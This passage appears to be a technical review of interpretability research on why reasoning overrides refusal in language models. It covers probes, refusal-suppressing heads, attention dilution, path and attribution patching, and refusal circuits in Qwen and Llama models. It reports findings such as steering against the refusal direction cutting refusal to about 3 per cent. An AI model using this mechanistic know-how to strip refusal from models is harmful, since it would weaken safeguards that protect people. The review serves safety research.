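Even if selecting training requests by misalignment score does help, that would not confirm that some heads suppress refusal, because the score uses the probe's output at two points and no information about heads. A large drop identifies requests on which the model currently fails, and training on those requests could help whatever the cause. The same requests would have the same scores under loss of support, where the heads that usually promote refusal stop contributing. Fine-tuning also adjusted all the model's parameters,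 so it might have strengthened supporting heads, weakened suppressing ones, or changed the way the model reasons. Scoring the Refusal Suppression Heads again after training would have been a useful check. If they still wrote as strongly against refusal in a model that now refused, training must have worked by changing something else.

### Probing one model with thinking on and off

Before looking at heads, Yan and colleagues measured where Qwen3-4B's internal states distinguish refusal from compliance in each mode.

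Their probe was a projection onto a difference in means, with the average score of the two groups in the training data as the threshold. They reported the share of each group's test cases that scored above the threshold. Perfect separation would put all of one group and none of the other above it, while no separation would make the two shares about equal.

Yan and colleagues trained one probe on harmful requests from HEx-PHI and harmless ones from the instruction dataset Alpaca-Cleaned. They trained the other on only the harmful requests, divided by whether the model had refused or answered. The first probe used 360 examples for training and 240 for testing, and the second used 180 and 120. Average cross-validation accuracy was 92.3 per cent with thinking on and 92.9 per cent with it off, though the paper doesn't split these figures by probe.

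| Comparison | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Clearly separate across tokens and layers | Clearly separate across tokens and layers |
| Refused and answered harmful requests | Separate at the end of the user's message and inside the empty thinking block, in later layers | Overlap within the reasoning trace |

The model thus detects harm whether thinking is on or off. When thinking is off, its internal states at the empty thinking block, among other places, show that it will refuse. The reasoning trace replaces that block when thinking is on, and the states there don't show whether the model will refuse or comply.

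The overlap may arise partly because the researchers averaged the probe scores over many tokens of the trace. The result mostly reflects the trace's long middle, where Ri and colleagues found outcomes poorly separated in Qwen3-8B. The groups were probably also small. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to about 15 per cent of HEx-PHI requests with thinking off, so unless the researchers balanced the test set, the model would have answered about 18 of its 120 cases.

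### Heads that attend to an empty thinking block

Because the empty block seemed to matter for refusal, Yan and colleagues looked for heads that attend to it. For each head and each harmful request, they found which earlier token had the highest attention weight when the model was about to generate its first token. They then compared this token between the two modes.

The researchers' main example is the sixteenth head in layer 10. With thinking on, it attended most strongly to the word "assistant", which opens the model's turn in the chat template. With thinking off, it attended most strongly to the empty span inside the thinking block. The researchers found the same shift in other heads and called them refusal attention heads. They interpret attention to "assistant" as reliance on reasoning to produce a helpful response, and they think attention to the empty span reduces rationalisation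 and so makes refusal possible.

They report that the most influential heads were in the lower layers. But in the plot behind this claim, point size shows the number of requests on which a head made the shift, not how strongly the head affects refusal. A head could make the shift on every request without influencing the answer.

The difference in prompt format could also explain the shift. With thinking on, the prompt contains no empty block, so no head can attend to one. A head that generally attends to nearby template tokens would attend to "assistant" with thinking on and to the empty block with thinking off, even if it had nothing to do with refusal. The researchers selected heads on harmful requests, so repeating the procedure on harmless ones would show whether the shift is related to harm.

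The abstract links refusal to heads that pay less attention to the reasoning trace, but the shift was measured at the first generated token, before a trace exists. The measurement compares two ways of starting a reply, so it can't show what these heads do when the model complies after reasoning. That would require recording their attention at the end-of-thinking tokens, where they could attend to the request, the trace or the template.

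The researchers tested the heads by removing their outputs, using a stronger design than the study of suppressing heads. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. Matching the layers matters because lower layers feed everything above them, so removing heads there may do more damage than removing heads elsewhere. With thinking off, removing the selected heads lowered the refusal score at the token inside the empty block more than removing random heads did.

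This supports the claim that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal. But the researchers measured the outcome with a probe score, and the paper doesn't report how many answers changed from refusals to harmful ones. They also chose the heads for what they attend to from the end of the prompt, but measured the effect inside the block, where the same heads may attend to something else.

Another result from the appendix suggests that the attention shift cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the average probe score inside the empty block after layer 22 from 0.336 to 0.188. Yet the heads that had shifted most often did so almost as often as before, with a drop of 0.8 per cent. The information these heads took from the empty block, or what later components did with it, must therefore have changed.

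All the evidence about refusal attention heads comes from Qwen3-4B. Three larger Qwen3 models also complied with harmful requests more often when thinking was on, but the researchers did not look for the heads in those models.

### Attention spread over a longer trace

Yan and colleagues compared runs with thinking on and off, but the length of the reasoning might matter too. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that refusal signals and attention to the harmful request weakened as reasoning grew longer. It also found that removing selected heads weakened refusal more than removing random ones, especially when the selected heads were in earlier layers.

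A head's attention weights sum to one, so there is a simple way for this to happen. Before normalisation, a head gives each token a raw score, and the weight of a token is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose the request has $n$ tokens with raw score $a$ and the trace has $m$ tokens with raw score $c$. The request's share of the attention is

$$A_{\text{request}}=\frac{n\,e^{a}}{n\,e^{a}+m\,e^{c}}$$

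If each of the request's 10 tokens has an attention score 3 higher than each token in the reasoning trace, the request gets 67 per cent of the head's attention when the trace has 100 tokens, but only 17 per cent when the trace has 1,000. The share falls because the longer trace has more tokens, even though the difference in scores is the same.

Dilution is not inevitable. The request would keep its 67 per cent of the attention in the longer trace if the gap between the raw scores grew from 3 to about 5.3. A trace that repeatedly mentions the request's danger could also supply the same information as the request, and a head that reads from those sentences could still write a strong refusal signal. This may be one reason why thinking sometimes strengthens refusal. To show that dilution causes an override, a researcher would need to restore the head's earlier output, or its attention to the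 request, and find that refusal returns.

The distilled models refused more often when Yin and Leong's team cut their reasoning short. The attention account could also explain this result, since a shorter trace leaves less text to compete with the request for attention. But a shorter trace may also leave less for suppressing heads to read, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

### Rival accounts or two parts of one

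The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they selected heads | By their contribution to a refusal probe | By a shift in their strongest attention |
| Position | End-of-thinking tokens | Start of the model's reply |
| Location of the heads | Scattered across deeper layers | Mostly lower layers |
| Proposed role | Suppress refusal | Support refusal |
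| Condition during ablation | After reasoning | Thinking off |
| Effect of ablation | Fewer harmful answers | Lower refusal score |
| Random heads as a control | Not reported | Same number in each layer |

Some of the difference in layer depth could come from the methods, since a score based on direct effects tends to miss heads in early layers. These two studies therefore don't show that support for refusal always comes from early layers and suppression always from late ones.

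Both accounts could be true. Lower heads might bring information about harm into the current position, and deep heads might push the output toward or away from refusal depending on what they receive. If the lower heads contributed less after a long trace, deep heads that promote an answer might be counteracted less, or might respond more strongly. The override would then include both weaker support for refusal and active suppression of it.

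An invented example shows why the existing ablations couldn't settle this. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is positive. With thinking off, the lower heads add 5 points and the deep heads subtract 1, so the score is 4 and the model refuses. With thinking on, the lower heads add only 2 and the deep heads subtract 3, so the score is −1 and the model complies. Restoring the lower heads' full support raises the score to 2, and so does removing the deep heads instead. Either experiment restores refusal, so each team could say it had found the cause, although weaker support accounts for 3 of the 5 lost points and stronger suppression for the other 2.

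A more basic obstacle is that the two mechanisms may belong to different models. Yin and Leong's team found heads that suppress refusal in models with a refusal cliff, and Qwen3's thinking model had little or no cliff. Yan and colleagues looked only at Qwen3-4B. Reasoning may override refusal through loss of support in Qwen3 and through suppression in the models with a cliff. A joint experiment should start by applying both selection methods to both families. The distilled models have no separately trained non-thinking mode, but a researcher can insert an empty thinking block and keep the requests that a model refuses without reasoning but answers harmfully after reasoning.

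Suppose that both groups of heads turn up in one model. The researcher could then transfer the outputs of one group at the end-of-thinking tokens from the thinking-off run into the thinking-on run, and measure what the other group writes as well as whether the model refuses. The main possibilities predict different results:

| What happens during reasoning | Restoring the lower heads | Restoring the deep heads |
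|---|---|---|
| Weaker support makes deep heads suppress refusal | Deep heads write less against refusal, and refusals return | Refusals at least partly return |
| Support weakens and suppression grows independently | Deep heads are unchanged, and some refusals return | Some refusals return |
| Only suppression grows | No change | Refusals return |
| Only support weakens | Deep heads are unchanged, and refusals return | No change |

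The test patches the deep heads instead of removing them, so heads that subtract the same amount in both runs won't appear to have caused the change.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ran a similar test in chat models after identifying detection heads, which respond to harm, and refusal heads, which write along the refusal direction. It swapped only the detection heads' output between paired harmful and neutral prompts, held the rest of the computation fixed, and measured the refusal heads' contribution. In five of six models, neutral output from the detection heads lowered the refusal heads' contribution on harmful prompts, and harmful output raised it on neutral prompts. The swap accounted for 19.5 to 34.6 per cent of the gap in one direction and 39.4 to 70.6 per cent in the other. Detection heads therefore influence refusal heads, but other components must carry much of the signal. Swapping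 the refusal attention heads' output in the same way and measuring the suppressing heads' contribution would test the first row of the table.

It would also help to make the reverse exchange, putting head outputs from a reasoning run into a run without reasoning. If the lower heads' weakened output is enough to override refusal, the model should begin to comply without writing a trace. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) used this direction on a task unrelated to safety. It recorded head activations for each token of a reasoning trace and inserted them into a run without reasoning, at the position where the final answer begins. It then removed the heads it had found and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of heads. A refusal experiment would need the same comparison, with the random heads drawn from the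 same layers as the selected ones.

Even if restoring the lower heads at the closing tokens had no effect, these heads might still influence the output through earlier positions, in the user's message or the trace. Deep heads at the closing tokens can read directly from those positions, and a patch at the closing tokens would not change what the lower heads had already written there.

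## Tracing paths between components, and what it costs at scale

A list of heads that matter for refusal doesn't explain how they work together. Suppose a model's refusal score is 4, and ablating either head A in layer 10 or head B in layer 25 lowers it to 1. The heads may form a chain, in which B adds 3 to the score only when it receives A's signal. Or they may work in parallel, each adding 3 on its own while the rest of the model subtracts 2. Ablating both heads would distinguish the two cases, because the score would stay at 1 if they form a chain and fall to −2 if they work in parallel. But if they form a chain, the researcher still wouldn't know whether A influences where B attends or what B copies.

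The arrangement matters for an override because, if A and B form a chain, a weaker signal from B may begin with A. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the same problem in a transformer that classifies jets of particles. Zero ablation showed which heads were important, but not which carried information independently and which mattered only through others. The researchers used path patching, which tests one connection at a time, to distinguish them.

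### One sender and one receiver

Path patching changes the output of one component, the sender, but only as one later component, the receiver, sees it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure as four forward passes. For an override, with sender and receiver both at the end-of-thinking tokens, they would be:

1. Run the model with thinking off on a harmful request that it refuses, and save the heads' outputs.
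2. Run it with thinking on, where it complies, and save the outputs again.
3. Repeat the complying run with the sender's output from the refusing run. Hold the other heads at their complying values, and record the input that the receiver now gets.
4. Repeat the complying run once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the refusal score.

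If the score rises, the sender can restore some refusal through that receiver. The third pass works because the receiver's input is a sum. Leaving out rescaling and any MLP blocks in between, the patch replaces one term:

$$x_R' = x_R + \big(o_S^{\text{refuse}} - o_S^{\text{comply}}\big)$$

where $x_R$ is the receiver's usual input and $o_S$ is what the sender writes.

An attention head computes queries, keys and values from its input. It compares the query at its current position with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much to attend to each, and the values supply the information it copies. An earlier component can therefore change where a later head attends independently of the information available there. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) tested separate hypotheses about the three inputs for induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase. One hypothesis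 was that the keys depend only on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

This separation is especially useful for comparing thinking on with thinking off. The states at the user's text are the same in both modes, so a receiver at the end-of-thinking tokens can behave differently only because its query has changed or because the keys and values differ at tokens after the user's text, including the trace.

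Studies differ in what they count as a direct path. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, hold other attention heads fixed but let the signal pass through MLP blocks on its way to the receiver. Holding the MLP blocks fixed too would give a narrower test. The sign of the result also depends on the direction of the patch. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) copied corrupted activations into ordinary runs, so heads that supported the answer got negative scores. If activations are instead copied from a refusing run into a complying one, heads that support refusal get positive scores.

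### Working back from the output

Testing every connection is rarely practical, so researchers usually start at the output. They find the heads that affect it directly, then look for earlier heads that affect those, and repeat.

Wang and colleagues used this approach to study GPT-2 small on the naming task described earlier, in which a sentence introduces two people, repeats one name, and leaves the model to supply the other. They replaced each head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the head's direct paths to the model's output. Patching three late heads, which attended to the correct name and copied it, greatly reduced the model's preference for that name. They then patched earlier heads only where their outputs fed into the queries of these three, and found four that steered the late heads' attention away from the repeated name.

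The finished circuit, meaning the components and connections responsible for the behaviour, had 26 heads in seven groups. Two of its features matter for finding how reasoning overrides refusal. Some heads copied the correct name only after the researchers had ablated the usual ones, so ablation revealed a route the intact model did not normally use. Two other heads consistently wrote against the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty during training when it is wrong. A head that writes against refusal may likewise be reducing the model's confidence on every request, whether or not the model reasons.

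The circuit covers only attention. Removing any single MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit also failed the researchers' most demanding completeness tests. Since a circuit for producing a one-word answer in a 12-layer model has these gaps, a refusal circuit in a much larger model probably will too.

Working backwards can also miss a route made of many weak connections. If 30 late heads each pass on a small part of a signal, each head's effect may be too small to notice at the first step, and the search then never reaches the earlier head that sent the signal.

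### The cost of testing everything

Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 attention heads, or 1,600 heads in total. A reasoning trace of 4,000 tokens therefore gives 6.4 million combinations of head and position, and exact patching needs a forward pass for each. If each pass took half a second, patching them all for one request would take 37 days.

Connections are more numerous still. There are 780 ways to choose two different layers, and each choice gives 1,600 pairs of heads:

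$$\frac{40\times 39}{2}\times 40^2 = 1{,}248{,}000$$

Separating the receiver's query, key and value inputs raises the total to about 3.7 million paths. (Qwen3-14B shares keys and values among groups of heads, so counting each shared input once roughly halves that number.) After two initial runs to save activations, each path takes two more forward passes. These counts treat a path as the same at every token position. Testing each path separately at each of the 4,000 tokens would give about 15 billion cases, excluding MLP blocks.

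The tracing must also cover many requests, because any single one may be unusual. Starting at the output and looking only at the end-of-thinking tokens makes this manageable, but it assumes that the important components act there.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using gradients. Let $\mathcal{L}(a)$ be the refusal score when one component has activation $a$, and let $a'$ be its activation in the other run. Exact patching measures $\mathcal{L}(a')-\mathcal{L}(a)$. If the two activations are close, a first-order approximation gives

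$$\mathcal{L}(a')-\mathcal{L}(a)\approx (a'-a)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

The gradient on the right measures how much a tiny change in each number in $a$ would change the score. For example, if the activation changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

One forward pass gives $a$ for every component, another gives $a'$, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore count three passes per pair of prompts, however many components there are. Their example is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

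Edge attribution applies the same approximation to a connection, or edge. Patching one path changes the receiver's input by exactly the difference in the sender's output, so the estimated effect is

$$\text{score}(S\to R)=(o_S'-o_S)^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_R}$$

The same three passes provide every term in this formula, so scoring the 3.7 million connections takes one multiplication each instead of millions of further runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced edge attribution patching in 2023, and Yang and colleagues used edge attribution to choose the heads for their onset study.

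### Where the estimate fails

The approximation assumes that the gradient stays about the same between the two runs. Attention often breaks this assumption. If a head splits its attention between one token and everything else, its attention weight on that token is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the token's advantage in raw score. If $z$ is 8 in a refusing run and −2 in a complying one, the attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12. But the gradient at $z=8$ is only about 0.0003, so the approximation estimates a fall of about 0.003. Kramár and colleagues call this saturated attention and found that it hid many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B.

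In an override, a head might attend almost entirely to the harmful words with thinking off and spread its attention over the trace with thinking on. If the researcher takes gradients from the refusing run, the estimate could make the head's query look unimportant even if the change in its attention caused the override.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for what comes afterwards. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

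Cancellation, which self-repair makes likely, causes another failure. Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the refusal score and later components respond by subtracting 2.7, so the true total effect is 0.3. If the estimate overstates the later response by 10 per cent, the total becomes 0.03, and the head looks ten times less important than it is. If it overstates the response by 15 per cent, the total becomes about −0.1, and the head appears to suppress refusal when it actually supports it.

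To reduce this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one additional backward pass per layer, or 40 in the example above. The method can recover heads hidden by cancellation, but taking absolute values discards the sign, which researchers studying overrides need to tell whether a head supports or suppresses refusal.

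An estimate can also have the wrong sign without cancellation. The MLP blocks in Llama and Qwen models use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, which dips slightly below zero before it rises. At $x=-2$ its slope is −0.09, so the estimated effect of moving to $x=2$ is −0.36, while the true effect is +2.

Integrated gradients can correct this by measuring the slope at several points between the two runs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined the idea with edge attribution in 2024. For $m$ points,

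$$\text{score}(S\to R)=(o_S'-o_S)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_R}\bigg|_{k}$$

where the gradient at point $k$ comes from a state part of the way between the two runs. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate for the function above is exactly +2, though it's exact only because the example is symmetrical. The calculation costs about $m$ times as many backward passes. The intermediate states are also mixtures that the model may never produce, a concern that applies to ordinary patching as well.

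Because of these failures, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to choose what to test. They rank components by the size of the estimate and patch them exactly, starting from the top. In the example with 6.4 million combinations of head and position, testing the top 1,000 would take about 1,000 further forward passes instead of 6.4 million. Exact patching also corrects the sign of the estimates and removes components that only appeared important.

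Patching only the components that the gradient estimate ranks highest will miss any important component it ranks near the bottom. To address this, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. A reported refusal circuit is more convincing with this check, since without it a head may be missing only because its gradient was small.

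### Three searches for refusal circuits

Researchers have used gradient-based searches on refusal in chat models, but the results differ in what counts as a part of the circuit.

| Study | Parts scored | Main model | Size of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Output channels of MLP blocks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20% of eligible channels |
| Yu and colleagues | Heads and neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons |
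| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Edges, including those of heads | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.27% of edges before layer 15 |

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied integrated-gradients edge attribution to six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They compared two runs of each harmful request, one followed by the opening of a refusal and the other by the opening of a helpful answer. They scored MLP output channels, the separate numbers that each MLP block writes into the residual stream. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected 25,395 of 126,976 channels for each of five categories of harm. Most of the selected channels were in the first few layers and the last one.

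On average, 57 per cent of the channels selected for one category were also selected for another, compared with about 11 per cent expected if each set were random. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. But the categories also shared the same openings, and the researchers measured the effect after the model had read them. Some of the channels may therefore help to continue a refusal that has already begun, without contributing to the decision to refuse.

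To test the selection, the researchers fine-tuned only the chosen channels to strengthen refusal. On requests about crime, the original Llama model refused 42.2 per cent of harmful requests and 1.2 per cent of harmless ones.

| Channels edited | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 83.6% | 2.6% |
| All eligible | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Lowest-ranked | 65.0% | 1.2% |

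Editing only the selected channels gave a much better balance than editing all of them. Across the five categories, it also raised refusal of harmful requests about 20 points more than editing the lowest-ranked channels did. In Gemma-3-4B the average advantage was under 4 points, and the results come from a single random seed. A random set of channels would also be a harder comparison, since the lowest-ranked ones may have little effect on anything. More importantly, successfully training these channels to increase refusal doesn't show that the original model relied on them to refuse. The study leaves out attention heads, so it can't identify a path by which a reasoning trace reaches the answer.

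*SafeSeek*, by Yu and colleagues, includes attention heads but doesn't score connections between components. The researchers looked for the parts whose removal breaks refusal, and also for a set that would be enough on its own to avoid harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this second set contained 0.32 per cent of heads and 1.38 per cent of neurons, and the rate of harmful answers was zero. In Qwen3-8B, it contained 0.87 per cent of heads and 9.1 per cent of neurons, and the rate was 2.3 per cent.

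The set of components that is sufficient for refusal differs from the set whose removal breaks it. In Llama, the sufficient set has about a tenth as many heads but more neurons. A low rate of harmful answers is a weak test of a model with nearly all its parts removed, because meaningless text would pass. Even if both sets are accurate, they don't show which head sends a signal to which neuron.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, come closest to tracing refusal from one component to another. They used the refusal direction at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to divide the problem in two. One search looked for edges that build up the projection onto this direction, and another looked for later edges that carry its effect to the output. They measured an outcome $m$ in four runs. Its value is $m_1$ in a clean run, which shows the effect under study, and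 $m_0$ in a corrupted run. It is $m_C$ when only the edges in circuit $C$ keep their clean activations, and $m_{-C}$ when only those edges take the corrupted ones. From these values they calculated

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_0}{m_1-m_0},\qquad N=\frac{m_1-m_{-C}}{m_1-m_0}$$

$F$ is the share of the effect that the circuit preserves on its own, and $N$ is the share lost without it. In the first search, the corrupted run used the same harmful request but with the refusal direction removed at every layer.

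A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, gave an $F$ of 98.8 per cent and an $N$ of 93.9 per cent on 64 new requests. The researchers also ablated the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, without requiring them to form complete paths, and the model's refusal rate fell from 93.8 to 20.3 per cent. A measure of refusal at the end of the prompt fell from 4.94 to −9.73, but stayed between 4.55 and 4.70 when they ablated random sets of edges instead. Restoring only the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15 brought the measure back to 4.10, recovering 94 per cent of the loss.

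That last test shows both that the edges matter and what they pass on, since restoring a single number at each prompt token undoes nearly all the damage. Researchers could test an explanation of an override in the same way, by ablating a suspected path and then restoring the signal it is thought to carry.

For the layers after 15, the researchers steered the model against refusal and searched for edges that carried the effect into the words it generated. Full steering lowered refusal from 98.4 to 3.1 per cent. Steering through only 8,000 chosen edges, about 4 per cent of the later edges, lowered it to 9.4 per cent. A random set of edges had no detectable effect.

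Splitting the search into two stages at layer 15 also produced a smaller circuit. The two-stage search reached an $F$ of 85.6 per cent with 10,699 edges, while a direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connected edges to reach a similar value.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that these circuits explain specific interventions and may differ from the computation behind an ordinary refusal. When they studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, steering the model along a sycophancy direction worked through 2,998 edges. But when they compared runs with opposite instructions, about 100,000 edges recovered only 77 per cent of the difference. An override is also a difference between two natural runs, so its circuit could be much larger than the one for removing the refusal direction.

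The edges in these circuits also don't specify token positions. The total of 260,956 exactly matches a graph of 15 layers with 28 heads each, MLP blocks, and separate query, key and value inputs, with each edge counted once rather than once per token. That is enough to find connections in a short prompt, but to explain an override, a researcher would still have to find out whether an edge carries information from the request, an argument in the trace, or the end-of-thinking tokens.

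### Attribution graphs and attention

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace connections between features instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. Features are units in a trained substitute for the MLP blocks, and researchers can often describe what each one responds to. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, the graph linked features for the specific danger to more general features for harmful requests, and these to refusal.

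This account of refusal is easier to read than a set of numbered heads, but the graphs hold each head's attention pattern fixed from the original run. They can show what information passed from one token to another, but not why a head attended to a particular token. If reasoning weakens refusal by drawing attention away from the request, that shift is already built into the fixed patterns, so the graphs can't explain it.

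Anthropic researchers later extended the method to attention. A head's raw attention score is a product of its query and key, so they could split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. For example, in an override, this could show whether a head attends to a sentence in the trace because that sentence describes the user's intentions. The refusal case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* involved no reasoning trace, so it doesn't show what an attribution graph would look like after thousands of generated tokens.

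### What a long reasoning trace adds

Memory is a problem even when gradients keep the number of runs small. In the model with 40 layers of 40 heads, suppose each head's contribution to the residual stream has 5,120 numbers, stored in two bytes each. Saving them over 4,000 tokens takes about 66 gigabytes per run. Storing each head's smaller internal output instead, typically 128 numbers, reduces this to about 1.6 gigabytes, and the researcher can compute the full contributions from it when needed.

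Attention weights are harder to compress because there is one for every pair of positions. Counting only attention to the current and earlier tokens, they take about 26 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens and about 410 gigabytes for 16,000, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Software can avoid storing them all at once by recomputing them in blocks, but this takes more computation.

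Like exact patching, attribution patching needs matching positions, and a run with thinking off has no position that matches token 2,000 of the trace. The researcher can set $a'$ to zero there to estimate the effect of zero ablation, but this measures what the head contributes to the complying run, not how the head's output differs from its output in the refusing run.

The hardest problem is that gradients do not pass through token selection. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, then selects one. Suppose "However" has a logit of 2.1 and "So" has 2.0, and the model always selects the token with the highest logit. A head that adds 0.2 to the logit of "So" changes the next token and perhaps the rest of the argument. But a very small change to the head's output would not change which token is selected, so the gradient through the selection is zero. Attribution patching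 on the finished trace therefore misses the head's effect on which tokens were selected.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu faced a related problem when steering changed the model's answers. They gave the steered and unsteered models the same text up to each position and compared each model's most likely next word, keeping only the positions where the words differed. This avoids comparing two answers that have already diverged. But the method measures one next word at a time, so it misses a small early change whose effect builds up through the later text.

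Gradients can estimate the effect of changing the probabilities of sampled words. If $y$ is a trace sampled with its answer, $c(y)$ is 1 when the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the probability of sampling $y$, then for a component's activation $a$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\mathbb{E}[c(y)]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[c(y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a}\right]$$

A component gets credit for harmful compliance if strengthening it makes traces that end in harmful answers more likely. The formula treats $a$ as an adjustable setting, such as the strength of one head throughout the run. Reinforcement learning uses the same identity and has the same weakness, which is that credit for one outcome is spread over thousands of words, so the estimate is noisy and needs many sampled traces.

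Exact tests avoid the approximation but require the model to generate new traces. Testing each of the 1,600 heads with 20 traces of 4,000 tokens would take 128 million tokens for a single request. Testing only the 50 heads with the highest estimates would reduce this to 4 million, but could miss a head that acts mainly by changing the words of the trace.

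## Experiments that hold the reasoning text fixed or change it

Gradients stop where the model selects a token, so attribution on a finished trace treats the text as fixed. Several teams have instead experimented on the text itself. They keep a trace, cut it short, remove it or have the model write a new one, then check how the final answer changes.

### Two routes to the answer

Reasoning can affect the answer through activations and through text. Attention heads at later positions read the internal states that the model computed along the trace, and these states can contain information that the text doesn't. Ri and colleagues could predict refusal from the state at the first token of the trace, even though the token itself barely helped predict it. Reasoning acts through text when an internal state makes one word more likely than another and the model writes that word, which every later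 position can then read.

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, far less than a state made of thousands of numbers, but it stays in the text once the model has written it. For example, a head might act early in the trace and make the model more likely to write a sentence that treats the user as a student. Later heads then attend to that sentence at the end-of-thinking tokens. Restoring the early head's output at those tokens would change little, so a researcher who tested only there would wrongly conclude that the head didn't matter.

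Zhang and colleagues also found that answer tokens in distilled models attended substantially to the reasoning but very little to the tokens that open and close it. They suggest that these tokens mainly mark boundaries and don't summarise the preceding text. Their figures are averages over all heads on questions unrelated to safety, so a few heads could still depend on the closing tokens when a model refuses. But patching only the closing tokens probably leaves most of the information that the answer draws from the reasoning unchanged.

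Holding the trace fixed doesn't separate the two routes by itself. An unaltered model that reads the same request and the same trace computes the same internal states, so fixing the words fixes the activations too. To separate them, a researcher has to change one and keep the other. Let $p_0(c\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the unaltered model gives a harmful answer to request $x$ after trace $y$, and let $p_\delta$ be the same probability when the researcher changes some activation. The effect within the run is

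$$W=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[p_\delta(c\mid x,y)-p_0(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

and the effect through the text is

$$T=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\delta}\big[p_0(c\mid x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[p_0(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

To measure $W$, the researcher has the unaltered model write the traces and then changes the activation. To measure $T$, the researcher has the altered model write new traces and the unaltered model read them. $W$ and $T$ don't have to add up to the total effect, because the same change in activations may have a larger effect after one trace than after another.

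### How much a trace settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much the reasoning trace determines the outcome in four models. They combined five benchmarks into a set of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, and added 500 borderline ones for this test because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set. They sampled five traces per request and five final answers per trace. A language model that didn't see the trace scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully harmful answer.

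They then compared the spread of scores across all answers to a request with the spread across answers that shared a trace.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and trace | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B (Llama) | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-7B (Qwen) | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

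The variation fell in every model once the trace was fixed, most of all in GPT-OSS-20B, but some of the fall is a statistical artefact. Suppose one of a request's 25 answers scores 1 and the rest score 0. The standard deviation across all 25 is about 0.2. The answers from four of the five traces then have a standard deviation of 0, so the average over the five traces is below 0.1. That is a drop of more than half, even though a single answer is no evidence that traces influence the outcome. When the outcomes are evenly split, chance lowers the average by about 12 per cent at most. How much of each fall is due to the traces therefore depends on how many requests had only an occasional harmful answer.

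Six requests on which the outcome varied give clearer evidence. The researchers sampled ten answers for each of five traces per request, using the distilled Llama model for three requests and GPT-OSS-20B for the other three. All 30 traces had an average score of either 0 or at least 0.95. The trace therefore almost completely determined whether the model refused. These six requests are examples of high variance and may not be typical, but researchers would choose this kind of request for patching between a refusing trace and a complying one.

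On such requests, whatever makes one run refuse and another comply is already present before the end-of-thinking tokens. Attention heads at those tokens may pass this difference on to the answer.

### When the outcome becomes settled

To see where in the trace this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after successive sentences and had the model continue ten times from each cut. The first sentence sometimes settled the outcome in the distilled Llama model, while the outcome settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. They suspect that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also much larger, so size could also explain the difference.

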